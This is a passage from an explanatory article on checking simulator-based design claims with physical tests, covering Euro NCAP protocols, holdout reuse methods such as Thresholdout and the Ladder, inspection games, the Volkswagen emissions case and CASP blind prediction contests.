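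| Lane keeping | – | – | – | 0.2 m to lane edge |

In the first three clusters, the simulated and measured deceleration curves must also score at least 0.5 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match. Euro NCAP put all these values in square brackets to mark them as provisional until it confirmed them with more data, but the 75% threshold has no brackets.

The physical tests can reveal sensor errors that the simulations may leave out. Makers may assume that the car's sensors recognize every object in their field of view, so the simulated car never overlooks a pedestrian. The track test would show whether the real car does.

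However, the commitment is only partial. Makers submit the colours before the draw but the detailed data after it, and they may simulate again if the comparison fails.

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026, updated in July) still refers makers to this procedure. Under the protocol, Euro NCAP draws cells to test for each scenario, with three to five from the standard range and two from an extended range with more varied speeds and impact points. It skips cells that the maker predicted to be red, since these score no points.

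Results vary between test tracks, so Euro NCAP accepts a predicted colour if the impact speed is within 2 km/h of that colour's range. If a car still misses its prediction, the maker can pay for two more runs, and both must succeed. These retests are much more likely to reverse a failure when the prediction is accurate. A car that achieves the predicted result in 95% of runs has a 90% chance of succeeding in both retests, which raises its overall chance of passing from 95% to 99.5%. A car that does so in 20% of runs has a 4% chance of succeeding in both, so its overall chance rises from 20% to 23%.

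A maker can also exploit the tolerance. If it expects an impact at 11 km/h in the motorcycle scenario, it can predict yellow instead of orange and will probably pass.

Some cells, including all head-on collisions between cars, are too dangerous for the track or too fast for the equipment. Euro NCAP draws cases from these cells at random, but the carmaker supplies the evidence, which can come from simulations. Euro NCAP reserves the right to test these cases physically. If it doesn't test them, a simulator error that affects only these cells can go unnoticed.

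The 75% threshold also leaves room for error. If a cluster has 12 tests, nine must meet the criteria. A simulator that would meet them in 90% of all cells has a 97% chance of acceptance, but one that would meet them in only 60% still has a 23% chance. Even when the simulator passes, up to a quarter of the tested cells may have failed. If an optimizer used the simulator to design the braking software, it might have exploited those cells.

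### Correcting the whole claim

Euro NCAP responds differently to prediction errors in its pedestrian tests, where a laboratory fires an artificial head at points on the front of a car. The carmaker predicts a colour for each point from the head injury criterion, a number calculated from the head's deceleration. Euro NCAP (2013) already required these predictions before test preparation began.

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impacts Protocol* (2026), the laboratory tests ten random points, and the maker can pay for up to ten more. Euro NCAP then calculates

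correction factor = total score of the tested points / total predicted score of the same points

and multiplies the predicted score of the whole grid by this factor.

In the protocol's example, the maker's predictions for ten points add up to 6.25. In the tests, seven points match their predicted colour and three do one colour better, which raises the total to 7.00. The correction factor is 7.00/6.25 = 1.12, so the predicted score for the whole grid rises from 154.25 to 172.76. If the tested points had scored 5.50, the factor would have been 0.88 and the grid score would have fallen to 135.74. Euro NCAP accepts factors between 0.85 and 1.15 and investigates the cause of any factor outside that range.

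Ten tests give only a rough correction. The factor of 1.12 has a standard error of about 0.06 by the usual formula for the uncertainty of a ratio, so it is less than two standard errors from 1. The maker's predictions might have been right on average, with the difference due to chance in the random draw.

A single factor also cannot show which of the untested predictions are wrong. If a maker has badly overrated a few points and slightly underrated the rest, the factor may be close to 1, and the dangerous points will keep the colours that indicate good results.

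### When the maker knows the tests in advance

Under Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), carmakers simulate crashes with dummies in the front seats and submit the results at least two weeks before the physical tests. A laboratory then repeats two of these crashes, the validation cases, with part of a car on a sled. The carmakers know in advance which two it will repeat.

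For the main measurements, the similarity score must exceed 0.5. Simulated and physical injury measures must differ by less than 30% of their limit, though Euro NCAP compares only those that reach at least half their limit in the physical test. If the comparison fails, the maker may have to show that the laboratory's conditions differed from the simulated ones. The maker can then repeat the simulations with the measured dummy position, seat deflection, belt position and crash deceleration, but cannot change the model of the car.

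These rules prevent makers from adjusting the simulator to fit the results, but not from calibrating it beforehand on the two known crashes. In *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, Klug, Ressi and colleagues recommend random validation cases to prevent this. They report that Euro NCAP is introducing random selection by 2026 for far-side crashes, in which the car is hit on the side away from the occupant, and they expect a similar change for frontal crashes by 2029.

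Pilot tests show that fixed validation cases can miss a drop in a simulation's accuracy. In *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing*, Klug, Schachner and colleagues compared simulations of far-side crashes with sled tests on two cars, including crashes outside the planned validation set. For the first car, the simulations were about equally accurate in every crash. For the second, the average similarity score for the dummy's movements was 0.57 to 0.59 with the seat at its normal height, but 0.54 at its highest. The drop is small, but the two planned validation cases would not have revealed it, because both used the normal height.

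A physical test can also show that a simulator is unsuitable for a particular measurement. In the frontal pilots, the simulations greatly overestimated one measure of lower-leg injury in the first car and underestimated it in the second. The researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from the simulated dummy, the simulated car or variation between tests, so Euro NCAP left lower-leg results out of the virtual assessment for now.

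### How many tests are enough

If a fraction p of all cases would fail, the chance that n random cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. When this chance is at most 5%, n passes in a row rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence. The condition is

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
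|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The last column applies if the checker decides in advance to allow one failure. A checker who plans 59 tests, sees a failure and then keeps testing until the numbers look acceptable no longer has 95% confidence.

At 95% confidence, three passes rule out only failure rates above 63%, so Euro NCAP's tests are weak evidence about any single scenario. They are stronger evidence about the average across scenarios, because the standard range includes up to 79 random track tests. If a car passed all 79, its average failure rate would be below 3.7% at the same confidence level.

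Random tests are a poor way to find rare failures. A checker would need about three million of them for a 95% chance of testing a design in the one-in-a-million blind spot from the earlier example, even if every design in that blind spot were bad.

The formula doesn't account for how severe a failure would be. After 299 passes, a failure rate just below 1% is still plausible. That may be acceptable if a failure means a bent bracket, but not if it means a collapsed bridge. The checker can select cases where failure would be severe more often than others, provided they know each case's chance of selection and give the cases selected more often correspondingly less weight when calculating averages.

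Recording measurements instead of passes and failures also helps to show how accurate the simulator is. Suppose a bracket must carry 50 kilonewtons, the simulator predicts 60 and the bracket breaks at 51. The bracket passes, but the simulator overestimated its strength by 9 kilonewtons, and another bracket overestimated by the same amount might fail.

### Correcting a simulator's average

Physical measurements can also correct a simulator's average score. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The checker measures a few randomly chosen cases and simulates both these and many others drawn in the same way. Then

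corrected average = mean simulated score + mean of (measured − simulated)

where the first mean covers the many other cases and the second covers the cases that the checker also measured.

Suppose a simulator predicts an average load of 60 kilonewtons for 1,000 random brackets, and an engineer builds and breaks another five:

| Bracket | Simulated | Measured | Measured − simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
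| 1 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2 | 63 | 58 | −5 |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | −3 |
| 4 | 66 | 60 | −6 |
| 5 | 61 | 58 | −3 |
| Mean | 60.6 | 56.6 | −4.0 |

The corrected average is 60 − 4 = 56 kilonewtons, with a standard error of about 0.65. The mean of the physical measurements alone is 56.6, with a standard error of 1.4. Matching the corrected average's precision without the simulator would take about 24 physical tests.

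The correction removes the simulator's average error even if all simulators share it, because the measurements come from physical tests. How much it improves precision depends on how well the simulator predicts differences between cases. Precision improves only if the differences in the last column vary less than the measurements. If simulated and measured scores are equally spread out, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them. In the example the correlation is 0.97, which is unusually high.

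In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used the method to evaluate controllers for a robot arm. Their version, SureSim, gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored how well the arm picked up each one and put it down in the right place. They then repeatedly drew 60 paired trials, each with a physical and a simulated result, and added simulations of other objects.

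| Controller and starting positions | Correlation between simulated and real scores | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Trained on many tasks, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Trained on many tasks, three positions | −0.05 | none |

The savings are relative to the number of physical trials needed for an equally narrow interval without simulation. For the first controller, SureSim reduced the average width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

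In the third case, Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest of the four starting positions. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was harder than the others, but it could not predict the subtler differences among the other three. Running more simulations did not help. The checker can use the paired trials to find out whether more simulations would help before running many of them.

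Even with a useful simulator, the benefit of extra simulations levels off. In the second case, about 500 provided nearly all of the benefit, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials.

The guarantee also requires the physical and simulated cases to come from the same population. The extra simulated objects came from digital libraries, and Badithela and colleagues had to assume that their 120 real objects represented the same range. If easy objects were more common in the libraries, the corrected average would be too high.

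### Random designs and the selected design

A simulator's average error is a poor guide to its error on the design an optimizer selects. The simulator's errors on the ten brackets in the first section averaged zero, so the average from testing all ten would have shown no need for a correction, even though the simulator overrated the winner, G, by 7 kilonewtons. Three random tests would have included G only 30% of the time, while testing G directly would have revealed the error.

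Corrections learned from random designs may not carry over to selected ones either, as Flynn found with genetic circuits.

Testing only the winning design shows whether that design works, but not how often the optimizer picks bad designs or whether the next winner will work. If the optimizer delivers hundreds of designs and people will use all of them, the checker should draw the random sample from those designs rather than from every design the simulator could score.

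When the aim is an accurate overall average, survey statisticians divide tests between groups in proportion to each group's share of the total multiplied by the standard deviation of its errors. Suppose 80% of the brackets in use will be ordinary designs, whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilonewtons, and 20% will be optimized designs, whose errors have a standard deviation of 8. Both products are 1.6, so each group should get half the tests, even though there are four times as many ordinary brackets.

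If a factory will build only one design, that design should come first. With a budget of 20 tests, for example, an engineer might spend:

- three on the selected design, to separate a real weakness from variation in materials and measurement
- twelve on random designs from the optimizer's highest-scoring 1%
- five on random designs from the whole range, or on designs about which the simulators disagree

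If none of the twelve fails, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of the high-scoring designs are bad. The exact split between the selected design and the random samples is a judgement. More of the tests should go to the selected design when a failure would be severe, and more to the random samples when the engineer will use the same simulator for many more searches.

### When an inflated claim pays

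So far, the designer may simply have been wrong. A designer may also exaggerate on purpose if the checker tests only a few cases. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Let g be what the designer gains from an inflated claim that goes undetected, L the loss if the checker detects it, and d the chance of detection. Inflating the claim pays on average unless

d · L ≥ (1 − d) · g

The loss must therefore be at least (1 − d)/d times the gain, where d is the chance that the tests find a false prediction. If 5% of a designer's predictions are false and the checker tests three, that chance is 14%, and the loss must be at least about six times the gain. With 59 tests, the chance is 95%, and a loss of about a twentieth of the gain is enough.

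Under Euro NCAP's scoring rules, the penalty for failed tests depends on whether a maker bases its predictions on simulations. If it does, the score for the standard range is multiplied by the share of tests passed. If it offers no evidence, which Euro NCAP calls self-claim, two passes out of three still earn 67%, but one pass earns nothing. Under self-claim with five tests, four passes earn 80% and three earn nothing.

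Suppose the car really avoids a collision in a share r of the cells and fails in the rest. An honest maker claims only the good cells and earns r of the available points. A dishonest maker claims them all, so each random test succeeds with probability r. If Euro NCAP allowed no tolerances or repeat runs, the average scores would be:

| Share of good cells | Honest claim | Inflated, with simulations | Inflated self-claim, 3 tests | Inflated self-claim, 5 tests |
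|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 77% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 38% | 16% |

For simulations, the proportional rule exactly cancels the average gain from inflation but adds no penalty. The correction factor in the pedestrian tests has roughly the same effect. Under the self-claim rule, inflation loses points on average, though only slightly when 90% of the cells are good and there are three tests. A similar penalty applies to simulated claims that fail the 75% check, because Euro NCAP then scores the whole cluster as self-claim.

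A maker that badly wants full marks cares less about its average score. If 90% of the cells are good and three are tested, an inflated claim has a 73% chance of getting full marks, while an honest claim has no chance. A fixed penalty for any false prediction would discourage inflated claims, but it would also punish honest mistakes, and makers might respond by claiming less than their cars can do.

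A checker that supervises many designers may not be able to inspect them all. If it inspects one in five at random and runs 59 tests on each, a designer with 5% false predictions has a 19% chance of being caught. To deter false predictions, the loss from being caught must therefore be more than four times the gain from going undetected.

The checker also needs to keep inspecting when designers seem honest. If it decides each time whether an inspection is worth the expense, it will stop once designers behave well, and they will again gain by inflating their results. In the standard solution of the game, both sides therefore choose at random, and some cheating continues. A checker that publicly commits to a high enough inspection rate can deter cheating altogether, at least among designers who weigh gains and losses as the formula assumes.

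Penalties work only on someone who anticipates them. They may persuade a company to examine its simulator more carefully, but they do not deter a search program that exploits simulator errors without intending to and never receives the test results. If the program does receive the results, it can learn to exploit the tests too.

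## Keeping physical tests unseen by the optimizer

An optimizer that receives test results can learn to produce designs that pass the tests without working any better in their intended use. To prevent this, engineers can set up a physical holdout, a set of tests whose conditions and results they keep from the optimizer. Each result that does reach the optimizer reveals something about the tests, so the holdout becomes less effective with use, and after enough rounds the designs fit the tests rather than their intended use.

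### How pass-or-fail answers wear out a test

Suppose engineers want a detector that tells cracked bolts (C) from sound ones (S). They test every candidate on the same five bolts and report to the optimizer only whether that candidate classified at least three correctly. The optimizer has no information about cracks, so it submits six detectors that give random answers.

| | Bolt 1 | Bolt 2 | Bolt 3 | Bolt 4 | Bolt 5 | Correct | Result |
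|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True condition | C | S | C | S | S | | |
| Detector 1 | C | S | S | C | S | 3 | pass |
| Detector 2 | S | S | C | C | C | 2 | fail |
| Detector 3 | C | C | C | S | C | 3 | pass |
| Detector 4 | C | C | S | C | C | 1 | fail |
| Detector 5 | S | S | C | S | S | 4 | pass |
| Detector 6 | S | S | S | C | S | 2 | fail |

The optimizer drops the three detectors that failed and combines the other three by majority vote. The combined detector judges all five bolts correctly. On any other bolt it is right only half the time, because the majority of three random answers is also random.

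The trick also works on test sets larger than five bolts. With 100 bolts and a pass mark of 51, a random detector that passes has judged about 54 bolts correctly on average. If the optimizer submits 100 random detectors and combines those that pass, the result judges about 72 of the 100 bolts correctly. With 1,000 random detectors, it judges about 97 correctly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack on machine-learning competitions and proves that k random submissions can raise the score on n test cases above its true value by an amount that grows as √(k/n).

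Ordinary work can have the same effect, even when nobody is attacking the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who wants to predict a yes-or-no label from 10,000 measured quantities. The analyst looks for quantities that correlate with the label in 10,000 training cases, keeps those that also correlate with it in 10,000 holdout cases, and combines the 500 strongest. All the data were random, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases. But the combination scored over 63% on both the training and holdout cases, because the analyst had used both to choose the quantities.

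### Counting the possible answers

A simple count limits how much damage the answers can do. If an optimizer receives k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^k different sequences of answers, so it can arrive at no more than 2^k different final designs. Suppose that any particular bad design would pass the final test with probability at most β. The chance that at least one of the 2^k possible designs is bad and passes by luck is then at most

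2^k · β

as Dwork and colleagues point out. In the previous section, 59 random tests without a failure ruled out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence, so β was 0.05. If the optimizer has already received one yes-or-no answer about the same 59 cases, the limit doubles to 10%. After five answers it exceeds 100%, and the tests guarantee nothing.

The engineer can compensate with a larger holdout. The table shows how many cases the final design must pass to rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence, if all the earlier answers came from the same cases.

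| Earlier yes-or-no answers | Possible sequences | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 59 |
| 1 | 2 | 72 |
| 5 | 32 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 194 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 329 |

Each answer therefore adds 13 or 14 tests. This is a worst case, and an optimizer that makes little use of the answers will do less harm. A measured load reveals more than a yes-or-no answer. If engineers report the load to the nearest kilonewton and 32 values are possible, each result counts as five yes-or-no answers.

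The optimizer gets less information about the tests from answers that are nearly always the same. Dwork and colleagues use this in SparseValidate, a method in which the checker stops answering after a fixed number of failures. With 20 answers and at most two failures, there are 211 possible sequences of answers instead of about a million, so 163 tests are enough instead of 329.

### The reusable holdout

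Dwork and colleagues also designed a method, Thresholdout, that returns corrected scores and not just verdicts. The optimizer has a training set that it can use freely, and a checker keeps the holdout. For each design, scored from 0 to 1 on every case, the procedure is:

1. The checker calculates the design's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the checker returns the training average. The optimizer could have calculated this itself, so it learns only that the two are close.
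3. If they differ by more, the checker returns the holdout average plus a small random number, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the checker stops answering.

The checker also adds random noise to the threshold. Otherwise an optimizer could work out the holdout average by making small changes to a design and watching for where the answers switch. With the noise, the result of any single holdout case barely affects how likely each answer is, so the optimizer cannot fit its designs to individual cases. Computer scientists developed this technique, called differential privacy, to publish statistics about groups of people without exposing anyone's personal data.

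Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true average until the budget runs out. Apart from constants and a smaller logarithmic factor, the holdout needs about

ln(m/β) · √B / τ²

cases, where m is the number of questions and B is the budget of corrections. Because m appears only inside a logarithm, the optimizer can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them need a correction.

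The constants are large, however. For 1,000 questions, ten corrections, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% probability, the full theorem requires about 17 million holdout cases, while drawing a fresh set of about 530 cases for every question would take about 530,000 in total. Dwork and colleagues did not intend their constants for direct use. In the experiment with random data, they used less noise than the proof requires and a holdout of 10,000 cases, and Thresholdout still reported an accuracy close to the true 50%. When they made 20 of the 10,000 quantities informative, the analyst could still find a good combination.

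### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted to protect competition leaderboards, which show each team's best score so far. Their method, the Ladder, needs no training set:

1. The organizer scores each new submission on the hidden test cases.
2. If the score beats the team's best reported score by more than a fixed step η, the organizer rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
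3. Otherwise the organizer repeats the old best score.

Small lucky gains therefore never reach the team. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a step of 0.1, a team can see at most 11 improvements, however often it submits. By Blum and Hardt's count, 1,000 submissions then reveal no more than about 184 yes-or-no answers would. About 6,500 test cases are enough to keep the reported best within 0.2 of the true best with 95% probability. In general, with a well-chosen step, the error after k submissions is at most of the order of

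(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The Ladder gives accurate information only about the best submission, so a team whose new design is worse than its old one does not find out how much worse.

The method also assumes that each team has only one account. If a team pools what it learns from several accounts, the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). An engineer who runs 20 copies of an optimizer and shares feedback between them should therefore treat them as one optimizer.

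Holdouts sometimes stay reliable after many uses. Blum and Hardt rescored 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary scores. They suggest that people are in effect already following the Ladder if they use a holdout only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their previous best. An automated optimizer that uses every small difference in score does not do this.

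### When every test uses up a specimen

Both methods come from a field where collecting test cases takes a lot of work but scoring another program on them takes almost none. In physical testing, each new bracket design has to be built and loaded until it breaks, so testing it under 59 conditions takes 59 specimens whether the conditions are old or new. Reusing the old conditions saves very little, since a new random load or temperature is often no harder to apply than an old one.

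The engineer can then draw fresh conditions for every round. Earlier answers contain no information about which cases come next, so 59 passes are again enough for 95% confidence in a design, no matter how many answers the optimizer has received.

Even with fresh conditions, repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad design passes. If the optimizer submits 20 bad designs, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 117 tests per design. This is far fewer than the 329 in the table above, because the allowed error is divided by the number of attempts, not by the number of possible answer sequences.

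Some test conditions, such as a specially built track, are expensive to replace. Engineers who have to reuse them can adapt the Ladder's method by returning a rounded result only when a design clearly beats the best one so far.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory cycle

New specimens are not enough if the test conditions stay the same. Regulators in the United States measured car emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a standard driving cycle that every manufacturer knew. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. They measured nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of air pollutants limited to about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

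| Car | NOx on the laboratory cycle | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | – | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that cars A and B were Volkswagens. Cold engines usually emit more NOx, but the road tests started with warm engines, so cold starts cannot explain the high road figures. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so it might have passed a road test done only on a flat motorway.

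The results led regulators to the cause. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected when they were undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. The agency issued a notice of violation in September 2015.

Testing more Volkswagens in the laboratory would not have helped, because they all had the same software and would have passed. Even a thousand passes on one driving cycle would give strong evidence of how the cars perform on that cycle but none of how they perform on hills.

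Volkswagen designed its software to detect the test, but an optimizer could produce a similar result without anyone intending it. Suppose a search program tunes engine software to save fuel and has to meet the NOx limit only on the laboratory cycle. If emission controls use extra fuel, the best-scoring software will reduce them at every combination of speed and load that the cycle leaves out.

The European Union added on-road tests, called Real Driving Emissions (RDE) tests, starting in 2017. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the California tests, later reviewed data on European diesel cars built before the change. It found suspicious NOx levels, which it regards as a sign of a likely defeat device, in 77% to 100% of tests and vehicle averages. A new standard, Euro 7, has applied to newly approved cars since 29 November 2026, according to To Vima's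 *EU Euro 7 emissions rules set new limits for vehicles*. Euro 7 keeps the RDE procedure, according to Auto Express' *What are Euro 7 emissions standards*.

Traffic, weather and gradients vary between trips on public roads, so a manufacturer cannot tune a car to one exact sequence of speeds. But the rules still set conditions for the tests, and a car could in principle perform well only under those conditions.

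Engineers who set up a holdout should list everything that stays the same from test to test, and randomly vary whatever could vary in use. For a bracket, the list might include the direction of the load, the temperature, the wall it is bolted to and the rig that pulls on it. If a single rig always reads 3 kilonewtons too high for slender brackets, an optimizer that receives its results will drift towards slender brackets, even if the loads change each time.

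### Blind prediction contests

Protein researchers have run a large physical holdout since 1994. Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) tests programs that predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins and other large molecules. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* sets out the procedure:

1. Laboratories that have measured a structure, or are about to, tell the organizers before they publish it.
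2. The organizers release the molecule's sequence but not its structure.
3. Research groups submit their predicted structures.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements.

Before CASP, researchers usually tested their programs on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this can bias predictions toward the known answers even when researchers are careful.

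The latest round, CASP17, released its targets from late April to the end of July 2026, and predictions had closed by 11 September (CASP, 2026). Laboratories had to keep their data out of papers, preprints, databases and conference material until the prediction phase ended, according to CASP's call for targets. Assessors may not compete in the parts they assess. The organizers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a Chinese news report by 毛 and 杨 (2026), credits a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin with several first places. The team's program runs several predictors in parallel and selects from the structures they propose.

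CASP avoids most of the wear described above because nobody receives a score until submissions close, and each round uses new targets. In the 2024 round, over 100 groups submitted more than 120,000 predictions for about 150 targets. If scores had been immediate, the groups could have learned a great deal about the hidden structures from that many attempts.

A good result in such a contest is weaker evidence that a predictor will be accurate on designs that an optimizer has selected. Laboratories measure structures for their own scientific reasons, and CASP's organizers pick the hard ones. Their rule of thumb is that a target is probably too easy if AlphaFold3 can predict it well. The targets are therefore difficult, but unlike an optimizer, the laboratories and organizers don't search for proteins that the predictors wrongly score as good.

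The contest also leaves out the most important failures in protein design. If a designed binder never attaches to its target protein, the two form no joint structure to measure, so the pair cannot become a CASP target. For example, Shanehsazzadeh's 90 failed designs for maltose-binding protein could not have appeared in the contest as complexes.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaFold variants and related methods dominated most areas of the 2024 round, so 100 competing groups do not amount to 100 independent simulators.

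A blind contest could cover these failures if its organizers took the targets from an optimizer's output. Groups would predict which of several hundred optimized designs bind, and a laboratory would publish the results only after the prediction deadline.

### Dividing the tests between calibration and checking

The drawback of withholding results is that failed tests are some of the best data for improving a simulator. The brick robots that Nehme and colleagues built began to cross the real course only after an AI agent had used videos of earlier failures to revise the simulator. If the team had withheld those failures to keep its test unseen, robots that slipped and fell apart in reality would have kept passing in simulation.

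Engineers can get some of both benefits by dividing their tests into a calibration set, whose results they share with the designers in full, and a checking set, whose results they never share with them. Kaggle divides its test cases in a similar way. In the contest that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 of the 12,000 test cases determined the scores that teams saw during the contest, and the other 8,400 determined the final ranking. Scores on the 3,600 cases could become inflated without affecting who won.

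With a budget of 100 physical tests, an engineer might use 41 for calibration and 59 for checking, which is enough to rule out a 5% failure rate if all 59 pass. Using 70 for calibration would probably give a better simulator, but even if the remaining 30 all passed, they would rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. Early in a project, when the simulator is still poor and nobody will use the designs yet, most tests should go to calibration. More should go to checking as the design gets closer to use.

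Dividing the tests into two sets keeps the check reliable only if the sets are independent. Brackets cut from the same sheet of steel may share a flaw, so they should go into the same set. Otherwise the designers can adjust the simulator to that sheet, and the check will make it look more accurate than it is. It also helps if a different laboratory runs the checking tests, since engineers who have watched a bracket fail will find it hard to ignore that in their next design.

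If new designs keep improving under the calibration conditions but not under the checking conditions, they are overfitting the calibration tests, and those tests are no longer a reliable measure of improvement. The person who sees this can tell the designers to replace the calibration set, but doing so reveals something about the checking results and makes the checking set less useful for later designs.

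Engineers sometimes have to show the designers the full results of a checking test. If the test shows that a bracket can collapse under a load it will carry in use, the designers need to know exactly how it failed. The test then becomes calibration data, and the next design needs a new checking set. A project should therefore reserve enough money and specimens to replace its checking set at least once.
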